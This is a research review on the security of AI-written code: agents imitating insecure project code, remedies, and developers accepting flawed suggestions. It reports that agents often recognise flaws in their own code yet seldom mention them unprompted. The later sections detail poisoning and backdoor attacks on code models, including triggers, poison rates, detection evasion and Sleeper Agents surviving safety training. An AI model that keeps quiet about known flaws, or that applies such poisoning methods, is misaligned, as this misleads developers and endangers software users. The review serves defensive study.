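Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents compared with having no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The effects are small, but the agents did not need to look at the neighbours and nobody had told them to.

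The effect was much larger in real projects, where the agent had to use the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. In each task, they deleted the code around a known memory vulnerability, and the agent had to rewrite it from a short description. Within each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task than in the other.

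One of the OpenSC tasks shows how the copying works. The missing code adds two bytes to a fixed-length array to build a file path, and a secure version first checks that there is room for them. A function for another type of card does almost the same job, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in both versions of the project. The agent wrote the check in the version where that function had one but left it out in the other, where the known attack succeeded.

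The five agents in this experiment gave secure answers less often when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure answers dropped by 35.4 percentage points on average, and by 25 to 49 points for individual agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

"Secure" here means that the project compiled and withstood one known attack. Sun and colleagues did not run functional tests on the C and C++ code, so an answer could count as a success even if it didn't do what the task required. They also chose tasks for which the project contained similar code to copy. Of 804 suitable vulnerabilities, only 253 had such code, and the final 20 came from about 50 that the researchers reviewed by hand. The 35-point gap therefore applies to changes that have similar code to copy, and not every change to a C project does.

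The agents copied particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbouring web applications had only kinds of flaws that could not occur in the new application, the new application's security hardly changed. When they had one kind of flaw, it was mainly that kind that became more likely in the new application.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings varied as follows:

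| Instruction to the agent | Gap across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| A security hint, or a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code | 11 to 32 points |

With a security hint, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 100% of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and in 68% when it was insecure. The 68% was a clear improvement on 42% without the hint, but the model still sometimes copied the insecure code around it. The hint narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surroundings more than the warning did for the two Claude models and GLM 5.3, while the warning narrowed it more for the two OpenAI models.

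In the web tasks, agents given the warning copied fewer flaws from insecure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style, but they also benefited less from secure neighbouring code. They seem to have relied less on existing code in general, whether or not it was secure.

*SoK* (2025), an earlier study of security problems in AI coding tools, found no benefit from secure examples. Its experiment used 200 functions that had both a vulnerable and a patched version. Models that saw the patched versions reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models that saw the vulnerable ones. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence about current agents because they used newer models, let them explore whole projects and attacked the resulting code.

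If agents do copy flaws, each copy can become an example for the next agent. Sun and colleagues measured only a single step, so this cycle is a prediction. They did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable examples would exploit the same mechanism.

### Safeguards elsewhere in the project

It can also be nearly impossible to write secure code without information from the surrounding code. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects. Each task was built around a real vulnerability and checked with functional tests and an exploit test. Experts marked which code in the project enforced security and which was a bad example to follow. Only 38 tasks had enough information in the description and the file being edited for a programmer to work out the security requirement. For 99 others, the necessary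 information was elsewhere in the project.

One task comes from OpenEMR, a program for managing patient records. The model must write part of a page for amending a record. Only users with a certain permission may do this, but that rule appears in a different page, and the pages most similar to the new one have no permission check. Models given only the file being edited produced no secure version in 18 attempts. When they were also given the code that the experts had marked as relevant, they produced 12. General knowledge of secure programming isn't enough for this task, because the secure version depends on a rule specific to the project.

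Most tools choose what to show a model by looking for code that will help it write a working answer. Yu and colleagues compared eleven such methods on all 145 tasks. Compared with showing only the file being edited, the best method raised the share of working answers by 8.2 points, but no method raised the share of answers that were both correct and secure by more than 3.7 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Showing the model a very large part of the project, up to 128,000 tokens, increased the amount of working code but not the amount of secure code.

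The content of the context mattered more than its length. Removing one kind of safeguard from the experts' selection lowered the share of correct and secure answers by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Adding one insecure example to the selection raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 points, even with the safeguard still present, while adding unrelated code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. These results, from different tasks and models, support Sun and colleagues' finding about imitation.

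Coding agents can search for safeguards themselves, but Yu and colleagues found that they seldom did. Of the agents' searches, 71% were for things like a file format or a function name, and 9% were for security terms. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their attempts, and in 41% of those attempts they didn't use it. When they saw it and used it, 34.5% of the answers were correct and secure, compared with 12.7% when they never saw it.

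### Flaws that models can find but still write

Sun and colleagues also asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the exact vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent cited another place in the project with a similar flaw. A model's explanation after the fact is not a reliable record of what produced the code, but this one is consistent with the experiment.

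The agents rarely mentioned the vulnerability unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

Blain and Noiseux found much the same with five older models, which detected 70 of 89 flaws in their own code. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these failures. When asked about bugs, a model has to look for them in finished code, but when asked for a new function, it has to make the function work and fit in. But Sun and colleagues asked only about vulnerable code, so their result doesn't show how often the same agents would report problems in sound code.

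### Security hints

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code, and the measured effect ranges from very large to slightly negative. The commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested gained more than 60 points from a security hint. Sun and colleagues found a substantial improvement in all three agents when they built standalone web applications. But Blain and Noiseux measured an average gain of only 4 points, with no effect on memory allocation, and Yu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points.

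Much of this range probably comes from differences in what a secure answer requires. A hint can lead a model to use a safe function it already knows, such as one that checks the length of a text before copying it, but it can't supply the permission rule of a particular medical records program. Yu and colleagues' tasks often depend on such rules. Their hint also made some programs reject harmless input, which lowered the share of working answers by 1.8 points.

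Flood found that adding a short hint to write secure code lowered the security scores of seven of the nine models tested, by up to 6.4 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. All nine models scored higher with longer instructions that included examples of secure and insecure code than with the short hint, though Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.1 points. Three models still scored highest with no security instruction.

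These scores come from pattern detectors, and Flood did not test whether the programs worked. A hint that leads to longer, more complete programs could lower the score by giving the detectors more to flag. The ranking of models without hints also raises doubts about the scores, since StarCoder2, a small and much older model, scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Flood's results are a reason to test a hint before relying on it, but they don't show that hints make usable code less secure.

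### Optimised system prompts

A developer can also put security advice in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates writing this advice. It first finds harmless requests that lead a model to write code flagged by the scanner Semgrep, then repeatedly rewords them to build a large, varied collection. It then tests a system prompt on the collection, has a language model study the failures and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that lead to the fewest flaws.

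The rewording step has to avoid drifting towards requests that cause no trouble. If p(x) is the chance that request x leads to flagged code, the software replaces x with a reworded request x′ with probability

min(1, p(x′) / p(x))

Suppose the current request leads to flagged code 40% of the time. The software always accepts a new wording that raises this rate to 60%, and has a 50% chance of accepting one that lowers it to 20%. The collection can therefore spread to new situations while still consisting mostly of requests that cause flaws.

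Einstein and colleagues tested the finished prompts on 250 new requests and compared them with a prompt that asked for secure code and named the type of weakness to avoid. With the comparison prompt, frontier models still produced flagged code 23% of the time. The researchers had selected the requests for causing flaws, so this is not a baseline rate. The optimised prompts cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48% relative to the models' starting point, and about as many programs or more passed their functional tests. The prompts also helped on 203 Python tasks from developers' real sessions with coding agents, which had not been given to the software. Creating a prompt cost about $150 per model.

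Semgrep served as both the training signal and the final test, which weakens this result. A prompt can score well by steering a model away from the patterns Semgrep recognises, while other flaws remain. Exploit tests on the same programs would show how much of the gain is real. The study also covers only new Python code from a single exchange, so it doesn't show whether an optimised prompt would stop an agent from copying flaws in an existing project.

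### Analysing risks before writing, or reviewing afterwards

A general hint leaves the model to work out which danger matters. In BRACE, a method from Xu and colleagues, one language model first reads the task and lists the types of weakness that could arise. The software checks these against the CWE list, adds MITRE's descriptions and countermeasures, and passes the result to the model that writes the code. For the clinic's encryption function, the list might include CWE-327, the category that covers ECB.

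On four open models, the share of safe answers averaged 33.9% with a plain hint and 91.2% with BRACE. Replacing the relevant weaknesses with randomly chosen ones lowered the share to 44.2%, so the gain doesn't come from security vocabulary alone. Listing just the numbers and names of the relevant weaknesses, without advice on how to avoid them, still gave 88.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models already have the necessary knowledge and need a cue to apply it. The method worked best with three to five weaknesses per task, and with 100 the share of safe C++ answers fell below 40%.

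Reviewing the code afterwards was less effective. When the same models checked and repaired their own drafts, 54.9% of the answers were safe. BRACE may have done better for a reason other than timing. In at least some of the experiments, a model with 31 billion parameters listed the risks for models with as few as 4 billion, whereas in the self-review each model relied on its own judgement.

Other results are also mixed. In Flood's tests, self-review raised the two Claude models' scores by about 6 points, made little difference to four other models, and lowered the remaining three models' scores by 3 to 7 points. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that having models refine flawed code improved security overall but could introduce new weaknesses. A high detection rate on review is therefore not enough, because the model also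 has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

### The cost in correct code

A remedy that makes code safer but stops it from working is of little use. Yu and colleagues ran both functional and security tests on the same answers, as did Xu and colleagues, so the effects on security and function can be compared. Besides BaxBench, Xu and colleagues used CWEval, a set of 119 shorter tasks.

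| Remedy | Test | Correct, before and after | Correct and secure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security hint | Yu and colleagues, six models | 56.9% → 55.1% | 12.6% → 13.9% |
| Security hint | CWEval, six open models | 81.1% → 80.8% | 49.7% → 61.9% |
| Security hint | BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.9% → 64.6% | 33.8% → 37.3% |
| Prior risk analysis | CWEval, six open models | 81.1% → 78.9% | 49.7% → 69.6% |
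| Prior risk analysis | BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.9% → 62.0% | 33.8% → 42.2% |
| Showing the project's safeguards, found by software | Yu and colleagues, six models | 56.9% → 61.2% | 12.6% → 18.1% |
| Showing the project's safeguards, marked by experts | Yu and colleagues, six models | 56.9% → 62.3% | 12.6% → 24.8% |

The CWEval figures are higher partly because each model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. The rows therefore show the effect of each remedy on its own test, not which remedy is best.

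Hints and risk analysis lowered the share of programs that work by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. In every row, the share of answers that are both correct and secure rose by more than that loss or by nearly as much. On BaxBench, risk analysis also reduced the share of working programs that were insecure from 49% to 32%, so the improvement doesn't come only from producing fewer working programs.

Showing the model the project's own safeguards is the only remedy in the table that improved both measures, probably because safeguards also reveal how the project works. Software can select the safeguards by tracing the path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation and collecting the checks along the way, but this achieved less than half the gain of having experts select them. Even with the experts' selection, three quarters of the answers were broken or exploitable.

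### Secure fine-tuning

Instructions to write secure code have to be included in every prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model's usual behaviour. Most secure fine-tuning methods train the model on pairs of programs, one with a vulnerability and one with the vulnerability fixed.

SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, is an early example. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short series of numbers, called a prefix, that goes in front of the prompt and acts like an instruction no human could read. There are two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Training concentrates on the places where a repair changed the program. For a token x in the repaired version, one part of the training loss is

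−log [ p(x | secure prefix) / (p(x | secure prefix) + p(x | vulnerable prefix)) ]

For example, if the token that selects GCM instead of ECB has a probability of 0.5 under both prefixes, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.8 under the secure prefix and lowers it to 0.1 under the vulnerable one, the loss falls to about 0.12. Another part of the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's wherever the two programs are the same, so that the model doesn't get worse at ordinary programming.

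SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model itself by training it on security repairs from the histories of open-source projects. The training makes the model more likely to produce the repaired code and less likely to produce the vulnerable code. The training data also includes ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's general ability.

Xu and colleagues retested SafeCoder and SVEN on newer open models. On the tasks where a plain hint led to 33.9% safe answers, SafeCoder averaged 43% and SVEN 64%. GoodVibe, a 2026 method that adjusts only the neurons most relevant to security, averaged 58%. Ordinary fine-tuning on secure examples did slightly better than all three, with 68%. SVEN's results ranged from 20% for one combination of model and language to 92% for another. On Java tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, it reached 21%, while a plain hint reached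 51%.

These numbers don't show which method is best in general. Xu and colleagues trained every method except SafeCoder on examples from the same collection as the test, which probably helped those methods. They also measured safety with their trained judge and didn't check whether the answers worked. But the spread in results shows that a method that succeeded on 2023 models can fail on a later one.

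PurpCode (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that reasons before it answers. In the first stage, the model learns to refer to explicit security rules as it reasons about how to write the code. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards security as well as usefulness, whereas training on functional tests alone does not reward security. The model is also trained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

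All of these methods require access to the model's internals, and each new model needs its own training run. A developer who uses a commercial coding assistant can add a hint, a better system prompt or a list of risks, but depends on the vendor to change the model.

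## Do developers notice insecure suggestions?

The failure rates so far are for unedited model output. A vulnerable suggestion does harm only if a developer keeps it without fixing it. To find out how often that happens, researchers have given people programming tasks, usually with and without an assistant, and checked the finished code for vulnerabilities.

### Two early experiments that disagree

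The best-known experiments date from 2022 and used assistants far weaker than today's. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours to complete a set of short tasks. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model (not the later agent of the same name), and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the internet.

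| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

In the encryption task, about half of the people with the assistant chose an unsafe cipher, mode or library, compared with two of the 14 without it. In the database task, 36% of the assisted group left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the unassisted group. The C result is harder to interpret because some people solved an easier version of the task, which left less room for mistakes. Nobody with the assistant wrote C code that was both fully correct and secure.

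Perry and colleagues conclude that people with access to the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Their evidence supports this for several individual mistakes but is weaker for an overall effect. After adjusting for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer across the five tasks were about 47% lower with the assistant (e^−0.63 ≈ 0.53), but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The comparison group was also so small that each person accounted for seven percentage points.

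On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. In the folder task, assisted people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5. But only about four assisted people wrote secure code, and they may have been more sceptical because they already knew more about security.

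*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found almost no harm from AI suggestions. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list, and half received short suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The researchers then checked the code for flaws by hand and counted a flaw as severe if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

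The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 10% more severe flaws per line in the assisted group. The results ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). On average, the assisted students had slightly fewer severe flaws per line. But they also wrote about 14% more lines and had slightly more flaws per function, with 2.21 in each function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for the students without suggestions.

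The assisted students didn't catch many bad suggestions, though. Sandoval and colleagues studied 24 assisted students whose finished code contained a particular memory flaw. Twenty of the 24 had accepted at least one suggestion with the flaw. Together they accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained it, but they didn't necessarily notice the flaw in the other 177, because suggestions appear whenever the user stops typing for a moment and people ignore many of them for reasons unrelated to security.

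### Why the results differ

The programming language and the kind of task probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues' C task showed no clear harm either. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third experiment, by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 people worked on two C tasks. Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one.

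In C, people make many memory mistakes without an assistant. The unassisted students in Sandoval and colleagues' study wrote about two severe flaws per function, so an assistant that made similar mistakes could hardly make their code worse. The Python tasks depended more on choosing a safe library or setting, which someone without an assistant may find in the documentation. In the folder task, people who wrote secure code tended to already know the necessary check or come across it while searching the internet.

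The assistants also worked differently. Perry and colleagues' participants asked for code in a separate window and could copy a whole answer. The students in the other study got at most 64 tokens at a time, inside code they were already writing, and they had two weeks instead of two hours. Differences between the participants explain less, since most people in both studies were students. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

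### Suggestions from a poisoned assistant

The flaws in both experiments were accidental. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how developers respond to planted flaws. They first surveyed 238 people online, about 90% of them students, although most had done paid programming work. Half said they trusted line-completion tools often or always, but only 12% said this of tools that generate whole pieces of code from a description. Only three people gave security as a reason for distrust. In a quiz, 41% found a flaw in the handling of a secret key, 18.5% found one in AES encryption, and 8.4% found both. When the researchers later asked by email about poisoning attacks, 92% of those who replied had not heard of them.

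The laboratory study involved 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Twelve of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten developers got a poisoned completion tool, ten a poisoned generation tool and ten no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned. Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the internet address for a domain name. For the encryption task, the tools suggested ECB mode and a fixed key written into the code. For the other two, they suggested code that would let an attacker inject database or system commands.

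| Flaw | Accepted from the generation tool | Accepted from the completion tool | Made without an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB encryption | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database command injection | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command injection | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Developers using the generation tool accepted the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those using the completion tool. Including flaws of the same kinds that developers introduced themselves raises the totals to 34 of 40 with the generation tool and 24 of 40 with the completion tool, compared with 16 of 38 without a tool.

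The effect varied greatly between flaws. ECB mode was rare without a tool, because developers searched the web and found examples that used a safer mode. The database flaw was just as common without a tool as with the generation tool, so the attack made little difference on that task. One developer who wrote secure database code without a tool told the researchers it was an accident that came from changing the code until the errors went away.

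The lower figure for the completion tool doesn't mean that its users were better at spotting flaws. Many copied code from websites, and pasting finished code didn't bring up a suggestion. Others typed out what they had just read online and ignored the tool because they already knew what they wanted to write. One security specialist chose a safe encryption mode but later, while fixing an unrelated error, accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode.

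Most users of the generation tool skimmed the code, checked that the output was right and submitted it. Security specialists did no better overall. Three of the four who used the completion tool ended up using ECB, compared with none of the six other developers in that group. These groups are tiny, but the specialists' explanation is plausible. They said they had focused on making the program work in the limited time, and most knew little about secure encryption in particular.

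### Are planted flaws harder to catch?

These results can't show whether people catch accidental flaws more often than planted ones, because Oh and colleagues had no group with an untampered assistant. Comparing their figures with those from other studies would be misleading. If s is how often a tool suggests a certain flaw and a is how often developers keep it once they see it, the share of programs that get the flaw from the tool is

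s × a

Suppose developers keep 80% of the ECB suggestions they see, whether or not the tool has been poisoned. A poisoned tool that suggests ECB every time puts it into 80% of programs, while an untampered tool that suggests it 40% of the time puts it into 32%. The poisoned tool does more damage, even though developers are equally bad at noticing the flaw with either tool.

When a planted suggestion is identical to an accidental one, as in the clinic example, developers should be equally likely to notice the flaw in either. Detection rates could still differ overall because attackers can choose which flaw to plant. In Oh and colleagues' quiz, fewer than half as many people recognised the encryption flaw as recognised the key-handling flaw, so an attacker who knew this would prefer to plant the encryption flaw. None of these experiments tested whether flaws chosen this way escape notice more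 often than a model's usual mistakes.

### Confident developers and ineffective checks

Newer experiments suggest that people still overlook flaws that don't stop a program from working. Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional Java developers each do one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read a Gmail account. The researchers told the developers that security would count.

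None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, no developer's program checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting, and without that check an attacker can impersonate the server. In the Gmail task, Copilot raised the number of working programs from 10 to 20 out of 22 but didn't significantly improve security. Since even the programs written without Copilot all had flaws, the study provides little evidence about whether Copilot makes good code worse.

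Afterwards, developers described their own solutions as insecure only 11 times, and eight of those were for solutions written without Copilot. The difference between working with and without Copilot wasn't statistically significant. Developers can therefore be overconfident without AI assistance, although Perry and colleagues found more overconfidence among people who had an assistant.

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received relevant advice and finished the task without following it. The other got code that accepted any certificate, asked Copilot to check it again, and received a fixed version. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of interest outside experiments, with people in real ChatGPT conversations seldom asking about the security of the code they requested.

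*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail how checking fails. Its 36 participants wrote short Python functions with a coding agent, which sometimes delivered code with a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The defects were functional errors rather than security flaws, but like most vulnerabilities, they didn't show up unless someone looked for them. In one task, for example, a program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds.

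The participants repaired only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They had usually done some checking, but often the wrong kind:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Two more repairs happened in other ways. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which was likely to reveal the missing refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the problem immediately, because the balance should be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the person rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

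Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain part of the increase. Vulnerabilities are probably harder to find than these defects, because the task description specified how to treat refunds, whereas an ordinary request for an encryption function doesn't rule out ECB.

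### When an agent changes many files

The results for line completion are a poor guide to how people review an agent's work. Someone who accepts a single line usually knows what the surrounding code should do, and may have had a different line in mind. A developer who receives a finished change has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Oh and colleagues' generation group, who accepted far more planted flaws, were closer to this second situation, but even they were reading short pieces of code for one small task.

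Some flaws in an agent's code also can't be seen in the lines it changed. In Yu and colleagues' medical records task, someone who read every new line could still overlook the missing permission check, because the rule requiring it was in another file.

Agents may also remove some of the warnings that make people look closer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, an agent that runs the tests and fixes every failure before handing over its work will give the developer fewer reasons to be suspicious.

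On the other hand, a team may have a second person review an agent's change or run automated checks on it, and these experiments included neither. None of them measured how many reviewers find a known vulnerability in a change that spans many files. The detection rate for such changes is unknown, and the laboratory figures for single functions shouldn't be used to estimate it.

Agents also need supervision while they work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews. People who knew of security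 or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than people who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't explain this difference, but heavier users may hear about more incidents and also have more requests to approve.

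## What have experiments on deliberate poisoning shown?

Oh and colleagues gave developers assistants that already suggested planted flaws. Since 2020, researchers have separately studied whether an outsider could produce such an assistant. They poison a model of their own and measure how often it writes the flaw they wanted.

### Poisoning code completion

Schuster and colleagues considered two attackers. The stronger one can change the model's weights, for example by controlling the server where a company trains it. The weaker one can only add files to public repositories that the company uses as training data. Neither can alter the developer's code or reach the model once it is in use.

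The researchers trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters (weights). The other, Pythia, followed the design of a Microsoft completion tool. The researchers trained both models again with poisoned files in the data, targeting three flaws at once: ECB encryption, the obsolete connection protocol SSLv3, and a setting that makes it easier to guess the password behind an encryption key. The table shows how the weaker attacker changed the GPT-2 model.

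| Flaw | First suggestion, before and after | Average probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0% → 100% | 8% → 88% |
| SSLv3 | 2% → 91% | 21% → 61% |
| Weak password setting | 1% → 77% | 8% → 25% |

The two measures differ because a suggestion comes first whenever it is more probable than each alternative, which can happen at a probability of only 25%. Pythia was harder to poison. SSLv3 became its first suggestion in 40% of cases, but ECB never did.

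Ordinary tests of usefulness would not have revealed the attack. GPT-2's top five suggestions included what the developer actually wrote 92.7% of the time before poisoning and 92.6% to 92.9% of the time afterwards.

These attacks affected everyone who used the model. Schuster and colleagues also tried to target a single project, using text typical of its files as the trigger. An attacker who could change GPT-2's weights made ECB the first suggestion in 74% of cases inside the chosen projects and 0.3% elsewhere. Outside those projects, the model's average probability for ECB fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, so most users would have received safer suggestions than before the attack. An attacker who could only add training files had less control. ECB came first in 50% of cases in the chosen projects and 22% elsewhere.

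The training data in this experiment had little other code to offset the poisoned files. The attack added at least 800 files, while only about 2% of the repositories, or roughly 56, contained code that chose a mode for AES. In Copilot's far larger training corpus, 800 files would probably have much less effect. The experiment shows that poisoning can work, but not how hard it would be to poison a commercial assistant.

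The defences of the time performed poorly. Schuster and colleagues tested two that look for traces poisoned files leave in the model's internal activity, and gave both a large advantage by letting them learn from the attacker's own files. Against one attack on GPT-2, the better of the two still missed 25% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless ones. In a collection of a million files, 1,000 of them poisoned, a filter with those error rates would discard about 450,000 harmless files and keep 250 poisoned ones. Across all the attacks, the two methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of harmless files.

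A third defence removes the least active parts of the model's last layer and then retrains the model on clean data. It stopped GPT-2 from ever putting ECB first but was less successful with Pythia. After the stronger attacker had poisoned Pythia, the defence cut the share of cases with SSLv3 first from 93% to 38%. It also lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, and requires a trustworthy set of clean code.

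### Twenty examples in a small dataset

A few poisoned examples can be a noticeable share of a small fine-tuning dataset. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) poisoned 20 examples, or 2.9% of a dataset that pairs English descriptions with short pieces of Python. They trained three models on it and gave each one 100 new descriptions that left room for a vulnerability. The attack used no trigger. Each run used poisoned examples from only one of three groups of weaknesses. The table shows how many answers to descriptions from that group were vulnerable.

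| Model | Unchecked input | Insecure configuration | Weak data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 14 of 34 | 12 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| CodeBERT | 4 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| Seq2Seq | 3 of 34 | 3 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

The 41% that other work often quotes is the highest rate, 14 of 34 descriptions. With so few descriptions, the margin of error from chance alone runs from roughly 26% to 58%. The highest rate reached 81% when Cotroneo and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples to 40, just under 6% of the dataset.

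Without poisoning, none of the models wrote a vulnerable answer. Their rate was far below the baseline rates of commercial models, probably because the clean dataset paired these descriptions with safe code. The models were also small and not very good at the task. CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters, and its answers scored only 48% for similarity to the reference code. Poisoning barely changed that score, which Cotroneo and colleagues take as a sign that the attack is hard to notice. But they compared the text of the programs without running them, so the score doesn't show how many answers worked.

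The 2.9% figure also makes the attacker's share look smaller than it was. The dataset had only 73 to 109 vulnerable examples for each group, including those used for testing. So the 20 poisoned examples were probably a substantial part of what the model learned about that kind of code, as in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

### Later attacks on larger models

Much of the work that followed tries to make poisoned data, or the vulnerable code it leads to, harder to detect. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared such attacks with the earlier kind in *TrojanPuzzle*, using models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of several suggestions was insecure. For the smaller model, the results were:

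| Attack | At least one insecure in 10 suggestions | At least one insecure in 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues' method | 42% of prompts | 57% of prompts |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20% of prompts | 39% of prompts |

These figures are not directly comparable with a baseline rate, which counts individual answers. If every suggestion had the same independent chance q of being insecure, then

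1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.42, which gives q ≈ 0.05

So a 42% success rate could mean that only about one suggestion in twenty was insecure. But if that rate were the same for every prompt, 50 attempts would produce at least one insecure suggestion for about 93% of prompts, and the measured figure was 57%. The attack's chance of success must therefore vary widely from one situation to another.

Yan and colleagues repeated these attacks on newer models with about 7 billion parameters in their work on scanning for poisoned models. They consider CodeBreaker, a successor to TrojanPuzzle, the strongest attack because it avoids detection so well.

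An attacker who controls the whole model can do more. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters to write vulnerable Python whenever the developer's existing code had a certain style. The developer's own code contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the prompt. In the most successful attack, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of cases where the trigger was present. Scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

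This attack takes far more poisoned material than the earlier ones. The training set for each type of weakness had about 13,600 to 32,700 examples. The attack also works only if developers download and use the attacker's model. The 95% figure is evidence of what a doctored model can do, but weak evidence of what someone could do by slipping a few files into another company's training data.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

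*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor, as a company that downloads a doctored model might hope. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. They then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to behave that way in response.

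None of the three reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved much like a clean model. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so we can't tell from it how often the code was vulnerable.

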